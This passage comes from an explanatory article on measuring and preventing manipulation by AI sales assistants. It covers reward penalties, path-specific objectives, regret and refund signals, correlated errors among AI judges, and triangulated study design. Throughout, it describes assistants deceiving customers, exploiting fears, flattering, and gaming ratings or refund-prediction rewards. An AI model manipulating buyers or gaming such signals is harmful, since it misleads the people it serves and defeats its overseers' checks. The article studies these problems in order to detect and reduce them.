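A positive total means that reminders score higher than silence. For the customer who starts calm, the sign of the total depends on whether we use his earlier or later preferences. The customer who starts afraid would approve of the reminders if surveyed before, during or after them. The only preferences that count against them are those he would have had if the assistant had left him alone, because he would have calmed down after a month.

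Even these preferences don't remove the incentive to influence him. The best plan by that standard is a single reminder in the first month, which scores +10 and keeps him afraid for an extra month.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that each either rewards questionable influence or is too cautious. Ordinary training on human ratings is closest to judging by the person's final preferences, because people rate a reply after it has had a chance to influence them. The most cautious standard allows a plan only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing, whichever preferences they could come to have. This rules out the reminders, since the customer dislikes them when calm, but it would allow an explanation of the age limit that he would welcome in either mood. But in many situations, this standard allows no plan except doing nothing.

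The numbers alone don't determine which standard is right. They could equally describe an app that reminds someone to do exercises he hates at first and later values, and in that case many people would trust his later judgement. Developers therefore have to decide which changes are legitimate before they can write the reward.

### Penalties for changing preferences

Once developers have chosen a baseline, they can penalise a system for moving people away from it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this with simulated users of a content feed. They scored the items each user chose under three sets of preferences and added the scores:

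Reward = score under current preferences + score under initial preferences + score under the preferences a random feed would have produced

A recommender that gives users new tastes and then satisfies those tastes gets a high first score, but its other two scores fall. The table shows the results for recommenders trained to maximise long-term reward.

| Preferences used for scoring | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
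|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After a random feed | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement somewhat, and users' preferences stayed much closer to the baselines. The higher engagement total was expected because the second recommender was trained to increase it, and it doesn't show that users were better off.

The method assumes that the baselines are safe and that developers know how people's choices reflect their preferences. Developers also have to predict how preferences will change, and errors in those predictions can make a manipulative system look better than it is. When the researchers trained an unpenalised recommender on a learned model of the users, its estimated total under that model was 7.17, but its true total was 3.36. The estimates still correctly ranked it below the penalised recommender.

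For the appliance shop, the baseline should again come from an assistant that hasn't been told to sell, so that the penalty doesn't discourage honest explanations.

### Removing the gain from influence

Another approach lets the assistant influence people but doesn't reward it for doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of a situation *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what it should be, as with a person's political beliefs. They exclude any effect an action has on the reward through the delicate part by calculating the reward as if that part were what it would have been under some default action.

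Suppose the customer's fear of floods is delicate, and the default is an assistant that never mentions them.

| What the assistant does | Actual chance that he buys | Chance if his fear had not changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a brief description of the plan | 30% | 30% |
| Explains the cover clearly | 40% | 40% |
| Keeps bringing up the flood | 60% | 30% |

An ordinary sales reward favours bringing up the flood. The path-specific reward uses the last column, so it favours the clear explanation.

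The researchers give the example of an agent that can reach an ice cream by a long route, or push a person into a river and take a shorter one. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person. With the path-specific reward, it takes the long route, but it still takes the short one if the person falls in by accident. Similarly, the shop's assistant would have no reason to frighten a customer, but it could still take advantage of a fear he already had.

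The method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the risk by simulating a recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific reward slowed the change in users' preferences without noticeably reducing the recommendations' accuracy. It didn't stop the change, and even random recommendations caused some.

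The reward is also difficult to calculate, because nobody can observe a customer who has heard the flood stories but is as calm as if he hadn't. When the interaction has more than one step, experiments alone can't identify these effects in general, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to choose which parts of the customer's state to treat as delicate. If the shop included his beliefs about the plan, the assistant would get no credit for correcting a false one.

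### A refund after 60 days

Suppose a customer exchanges 20 messages with the assistant, buys the plan and asks for a refund 60 days later. One misleading answer may have led to the refund request, or she may have found a better price elsewhere. If the software spreads the penalty for the refund evenly over the conversation, it discourages the honest replies as much as any misleading one. With enough conversations, training could separate the replies that lead to refunds from the rest, but refunds are rare, and if the shop updates the assistant weekly, it will have changed about eight times before the customer asks for a refund.

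Many training methods also give less weight to later rewards. If the weight fell by 5% a day, a €200 penalty after 60 days would count for only about €9, so the assistant would still gain about €31 from a €40 sale that was certain to end in a refund.

Developers therefore have good reason to prefer quick signals, but even a short delay can distort what a model learns. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of commercial chatbots, reports on models that predicted whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs up. When a chatbot asked a clarifying question, users often waited for a concrete answer before giving a thumbs up, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common.

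A shop could similarly train a model to predict refunds from the transcript and use the predictions as an immediate reward. The assistant would then learn to produce transcripts with a low predicted chance of a refund. If buyers who were never told about the age limit had rarely asked for their money back within 60 days, leaving it out would raise the reward.

Carroll and colleagues show that waiting longer for the reward can reveal the downsides of influence, such as when misleading headlines attract clicks at first but later drive readers away. A longer wait also gives the system time to influence users in slower ways and to collect more reward from doing so. A reward measured over one year might discourage the shop's assistant from hiding the age limit, but encourage it to keep a customer afraid of floods until he renews.

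### Keeping some signals out of training

These results are a strong reason to keep at least one signal out of the reward. In the shopping and booking experiments, the ratings used for training improved while the assistants got worse, and the researchers could see this only because they had separate measures. If they had added those measures to the reward, they would have needed new ones to check the result.

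If a signal is kept out of training, the assistant can't learn from it. Simulated outcomes improved people's decisions because the researchers put a better signal into the reward. A team with only one good measure of regret has to choose whether to train on it or reserve it for testing whether the assistant has improved.

A signal kept out of training can still be gamed, because companies can use it to choose which model to release. Suppose the shop builds 20 versions of its assistant without using regret, tests each on 500 buyers and releases the one with the lowest regret rate. If the true rate is 12% for all of them, the released version will have a measured rate of about 9.3% on average, through luck alone. This selection would also favor a version whose deceptions are harder to discover.

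The path-specific experiment suggests how this can build up. Each recommender learned to predict clicks, and the software periodically copied the highest-scoring recommenders and deleted the lowest-scoring ones. Changing only the score used for this selection made users' preferences drift less. A company that builds each new assistant from the previous month's highest-scoring one is applying a similar kind of selection, although it works more slowly than direct training.

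A signal can also affect training through the selection of examples, even when it isn't used as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* rejected its models of user reactions as a direct reward, partly because a chatbot could exploit their biases, but still used them to help rank candidate replies when selecting training examples. This probably reduces the optimization pressure on the signal, but doesn't remove it.

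An outside auditor can limit the problem by keeping the regret data private and telling the shop only whether a version passed. But the shop can keep submitting versions until one passes. If a manipulative assistant has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such versions will pass. The auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts, test each version on new customers and publish the failures along with the pass.

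## Combining several signals

Using several signals at once seems sensible, because a company that has learned to keep regret low may still fail a comprehension check. A second signal adds less if it is wrong about the same buyers as the first, so three surveys that all miss the same deceptions give little more protection than one.

### What a second signal adds

Suppose again that the appliance shop's assistant manipulates 100 of 1,000 buyers. As in the earlier regret example, a signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability that a buyer was manipulated from 10% to 25%. A second such signal triples the odds again only if its errors are independent of the first one's. Among manipulated buyers, those who give one signal must be no more likely than the rest to give the other, and the same must hold among genuine buyers.

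| Signals that point to manipulation | Probability if their errors are independent | Probability if each one repeats the first |
|---|---|---|
| None measured yet | 10% | 10% |
| One | 25% | 25% |
| Two | 50% | 25% |
| Three | 75% | 25% |

The last column applies if, for example, the shop counts a complaint and a refund request from the same email as separate evidence. Most real cases fall in between. Suppose 60% of manipulated buyers who report regret also ask for a refund, while 40% of genuine buyers who report regret do. Among regretful buyers, a refund request then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it raises the probability of manipulation from 25% to 33%.

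Even the 75% figure is of limited use, because it applies to very few people. If each signal appears in 30% of manipulated buyers and 10% of genuine ones, all three appear together in about three of the 100 manipulated buyers and one genuine buyer. A shop that investigated only buyers with all three signals would miss the other 97 manipulated buyers. If it investigated everyone with at least one signal, it would find 66 of the 100 manipulated buyers, but would also investigate 244 genuine ones.

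Doctors face the same problem when they repeat a test. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) examined patients who had taken a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test found nine of ten cancers. If the errors were independent, counting a positive on either test should catch 99% of cancers, but the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so the pair caught 90%. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate. The false alarms also overlapped, so both tests were negative for 86.4% of the patients without cancer, compared with the 81.1% expected if the errors were independent.

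### Signals that wait for the truth

Buyers usually have to discover a problem before they regret a purchase, refuse to endorse it or request a refund. In the earlier regret example, one third of manipulated buyers had done so. Suppose each of these three signals appears in 70% of the manipulated buyers who have discovered the problem and in 10% of everyone else, and that nothing else links the signals. A buyer who shows none of them still has a 7.0% chance of having been manipulated. Wrongly treating the signals as independent would give 5.0%.

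Adding more signals of this kind could not bring the figure below 6.9%, because manipulated buyers who haven't found out behave just like genuine ones. A comprehension question doesn't have this limit. Suppose the assistant deceived all 100 manipulated buyers about the age limit, and 75% of them got a question about it wrong on the day of the sale, compared with 20% of genuine buyers. For someone who gave none of the other signals, a right answer would lower the probability of manipulation from 7.0% to 2.3%.

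*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports a case in which two signals failed together. Readers who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search engine, and the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar did not differ significantly between any of the groups. A company could have cited both results as evidence that its chatbot treated readers well. Differences emerged only after the researchers explained which books were sponsored.

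| Signal | What it needs in order to detect manipulation | Someone it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, exit or endorsement | The buyer discovers a problem. | The woman whose old washing machine still works |
| Comprehension check | The evaluator asks about the right fact. | The man who feared another flood |
| Disclosure test | The buyer changes her mind when someone explains the influence. | A buyer who has since thought of new reasons for her purchase |
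| Dominated option | The buyer picks the worse of two comparable options. | A customer whom a false deadline pushed into a suitable plan |

*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines triangulation as combining approaches whose main sources of bias are unrelated. Agreement between them is most convincing when the biases would push the results in opposite directions. For example, asking customers about the age limit before a sale can prompt them to check it, which makes the assistant look better than it is. The assistant can look worse than it is when revealing a commission annoys people who chose well. If both tests suggest a problem, neither bias alone can explain both results.

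### Panels of AI judges

An evaluator also has to read thousands of transcripts, so she may ask several language models whether each conversation was manipulative. Agreement among the models doesn't confirm that they are right, because they may make the same mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges pick the better of two answers. Their main panel consisted of five small open models, each prompted in two ways. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.206, and the researchers calculated how many independent judges would provide as much evidence:

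10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

Better models still shared errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer. But in the newer study, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from one company, so using models from different companies may not help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel can even do worse than its best member, because the weaker models outvote it.

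Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find the mistakes that judges share. For the appliance shop, experts could read a few hundred transcripts from assistants whose instructions they know, and check which kinds of manipulation all the judges overlook. Flattery would be a good place to start, since people rarely notice it either.

### Why one total score is a bad idea

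*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) combines compliance, trust and emotional reaction into a single index of how vulnerable a user is. In a study of 120 people, manipulative replies produced average scores of 0.46 to 0.58, compared with 0.22 for neutral ones. But someone who calmly follows bad advice can get the same score as someone who becomes upset and rejects it. The study is also weak evidence for the index, because the paper reports the correlation between the index and the strength of the manipulation as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another.

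Reporting results separately can reveal differences that a total would hide. In the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues also measured what people did after changing their minds. In the policy conversations, the model made people more likely to sign a petition than the one-sided cards did, but not significantly more likely to donate. In finance, it made them more likely to invest a bonus, but not more likely to ask for professional advice. In health, it had no significant effect on either kind of action.

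Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, British financial companies already have to look at several measures to monitor whether customers get good outcomes. The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), a review that included a survey of 56 companies, praises a company that combined customer feedback, complaints and performance data with direct tests of outcomes. It criticises companies that used conversion rates as a substitute for customer outcomes, relied on indicators that react late, or couldn't explain their thresholds. The FCA's *Consumer understanding* also recommends using chat transcripts and data on customers who abandon a process. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes good practice and areas of improvement* (2026), a law firm's summary of a related review, describes companies that put feedback, complaints and behavioural data on one dashboard.

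These are sensible practices, but complaints, feedback and cancellations can all fail together.

### A study of the insurance assistant

*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* advises researchers to choose complementary approaches in advance and interpret the results together. The appliance shop could do this in one study by randomly assigning customers to its usual selling assistant, a neutral assistant or a page of plain product information. Comparing the two assistants would show the effect of the instruction to sell, and comparing the neutral assistant with the page would show the effect of having a conversation.

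The shop offers the same cover under two brand names, at €150 and €180, so anyone who pays €180 has made a provable mistake. The insurer pays a commission on every sale in all three groups.

| When | What the researchers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before any contact | They ask customers to rate the plans and say what matters to them, then assign the groups. | Where beliefs and priorities started |
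| Just before purchase | They ask a random half of customers the comprehension questions, and ask the rest straight after they decide. | What customers understand, and whether asking changes sales |
| At purchase | They record which brand each buyer chooses. | How many buyers choose the dominated option |
| For the next eight weeks | They offer a full refund through a single button, on the same terms in every group. | How many leave when leaving is easy |
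| After four weeks | They ask all buyers, including those who have cancelled, whether they stand by their choice. | Endorsement |
| Immediately afterwards | They tell a random half about the commission and then about how the sale was made, and ask again after each step. They ask the others again without telling them anything. | The effect of disclosure |
| A week later | They ask everyone once more, then tell the remaining buyers. | Whether first reactions last |

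The researchers should show the disclosure to buyers who haven't complained as well as those who have. Fanshawe and colleagues explain that when only people with a positive first test get a second one, the second can't find anyone the first missed. Using complaints as the first test would leave out the contented buyers, for whom the disclosure is most useful as a test.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) is a good model for this part of the study. In a UK experiment with three groups, the researchers kept the chatbot the same and varied only what the survey platform disclosed. They also checked that people didn't drop out of one group more than another. Disclosing that the chatbot was intended to persuade made it less persuasive. The shop's study would instead test the effect of disclosure after a sale.

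To detect a difference when 40% of buyers withdraw their endorsement in one group and 25% in the other, with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, the researchers need to give the disclosure to about 150 buyers in each group. If 12% of customers buy from the neutral assistant and half of the buyers hear the disclosure, the study needs 2,500 customers per group.

A small pilot is worth running first. In a pilot of the e-book experiment, almost everyone took the cash when it was $2, which would have hidden any difference between the groups, so the researchers lowered it to $1.

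Before the first customer arrives, the researchers should publish the questions, survey dates, pass mark, group sizes, main comparisons and the result that would lead the shop to withdraw the assistant. The e-book researchers registered a prediction that readers would not change their minds after the explanation, so anyone can see that the prediction was wrong.

A university or independent auditor should collect the answers directly from customers, and get the cancellation records from the payment provider where possible. The shop supplies the transcripts and the assistants' instructions, but receives only totals, and only after the study ends. This also keeps the answers out of the assistants' training. The analysts should see the groups labelled only as A, B and C until they finish the main comparisons.

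**Missing answers.** Suppose the researchers tell 150 buyers from each assistant, and 120 in each group reply. Of those, 30% withdraw their endorsement of a purchase from the selling assistant and 15% from the neutral one. In the worst case, none of the missing buyers from the selling assistant would have withdrawn and all of those from the neutral one would have. The true figures would then be 24% and 32%, which reverses the result. With 140 replies from each group and the same percentages, the worst case is 28% against 21%, so the selling assistant still looks worse. Money is therefore better spent on following up with the missing buyers than on recruiting more customers who won't reply.

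### Three invented results

The figures below are all invented. Each cell gives the result for the selling assistant, then for the neutral one.

| Measure | Content until told | Informed but leaving | Drawn to the cheaper brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who buy | 30% / 12% | 28% / 12% | 14% / 12% |
| Buyers who pass the comprehension check | 81% / 83% | 85% / 84% | 83% / 84% |
| Buyers who cancel within four weeks | 3% / 3% | 25% / 8% | 4% / 4% |
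| Buyers who endorse their choice before disclosure | 88% / 89% | 74% / 88% | 90% / 89% |
| Buyers who endorse it after disclosure | 45% / 80% | 68% / 80% | 82% / 80% |
| Buyers who choose the €150 brand | 72% / 71% | 70% / 71% | 93% / 70% |

**Content until told.** Judged only by sales, cancellations and endorsement, the selling assistant did very well. The collapse after disclosure suggests that many sales depended on something buyers didn't know. They had passed the comprehension check, so what they didn't know was probably how the assistant influenced them. Annoyance about the commission can't explain most of the collapse, because buyers from the neutral assistant heard about the same commission. But the selling assistant may have used fair means to persuade more hesitant people, who might drop the plan after any bad news. To check this, the researchers could tell some new buyers a true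 and equally unwelcome fact unrelated to the advice, such as the shop's record of late deliveries. If just as many withdraw, hesitancy is the better explanation.

Suppose most of these buyers understand the plan but cancel within three days. Most likely, they bought under pressure that soon wore off, which a knowledge test wouldn't detect. However, the selling assistant may have mentioned the refund button more often, and informed customers may have bought the plan to try it. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could require new customers to confirm their purchase the next morning. People who bought under pressure would often fail to confirm, while those who wanted a trial would confirm and perhaps cancel later. The researchers could also check the transcripts to see how often each assistant mentioned refunds.

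**Ratings rise for the cheaper brand.** Here customers' ratings of the €150 brand rise by 30 points with the selling assistant and 8 with the neutral one. The best explanation is that the selling assistant explained clearly that the two brands offer identical cover. But it may have been steering people towards that brand for a reason unrelated to price. The Bayreuth chatbot, for example, also improved investors' choices when the fund it had to promote happened to be the better one. To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers should swap the prices for new customers. Buyers will choose the other brand, now the cheaper one, if they have learned to compare, but will still choose the original brand if the assistant has been steering them.

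### Cost and privacy

Moving 5,000 customers away from the selling assistant costs the shop about €36,000 in earnings if it makes €40 on each plan and the sales rate drops from 30% to 12% with either the neutral assistant or plain information. The shop shouldn't have been making some of that money. The researchers also have to follow up about 1,350 buyers.

A small shop can't afford this, but the company that supplies its assistant could run one study across many shops. If a shop already tracks cancellations and can add only one measure, it should choose a comprehension check or a disclosure test over a regret survey, since the survey would mostly repeat what cancellations already show.

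Privacy is harder to protect when an auditor combines signals. To find out whether the same people regret their choices, cancel and fail the check, the auditor has to link each person's records, including transcripts that may mention debts, illnesses or a flooded home. The auditor can replace names with codes, store the key separately and delete the transcripts on a fixed date. It can then publish how often the signals occur together without releasing anyone's record, and leave out groups so small that a reader could recognise someone.

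### Experimenting with manipulation

If the shop already uses the selling assistant, the study exposes nobody to more manipulation than before, and two thirds of the participants probably get something fairer. But researchers who build a manipulative assistant for a study cause the manipulation themselves. Giving real customers a false deadline may also break consumer law, even when it is done for research.

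Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they used invented funds and supplements. A review board within Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. Afterwards, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz on whether they had understood it. This precaution is sensible because false beliefs can outlast a correction. However, using invented products makes the experiment less realistic, since people may be less careful with an invented fund than with their savings.

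Consent is another difficulty, because telling people in advance that an assistant may manipulate them changes how they respond. The e-book researchers, whose study Princeton's ethics board approved, recruited only people who had agreed in general to take part in studies involving deception. These people may be more suspicious than ordinary shoppers. If so, the study would underestimate the effect.

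For the insurance study, customers could agree to test different versions of a sales service, then receive a full explanation and a refund offer at the end. An independent board should be able to stop the study early if one group is clearly coming to harm. Customers whose washing machines aren't covered should be told before the final report comes out.

### Would any company agree to this?

One objection is that a company profiting from manipulation has no reason to look for it. The FTC alleged that Amazon had internal evidence of a problem and still put subscriber numbers first. Google DeepMind tested its own model for manipulation and published the results, but it wasn't earning money from the participants' decisions.

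Regulation can change the incentive. One company in the FCA's review examined the applicants it had rejected and found that some of its marketing partners were sending many people with too little income or savings. It ended two of those partnerships and lost potential customers as a result. But in the review, the FCA doesn't ask companies to compare a selling assistant with a neutral one. Without that comparison, a company can collect many indicators and still not know what effect its sales instructions have.

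Outside researchers can do part of the study without the shop's permission. They can recruit people to use the shop's public assistant or a neutral one, give them money to spend, test their understanding and ask again later. They can't see the assistant's instructions or the shop's cancellation records, so they could base their disclosures only on the transcripts. A regulator with the power to demand both could fill this gap, starting with the companies whose results in outside studies look worst.
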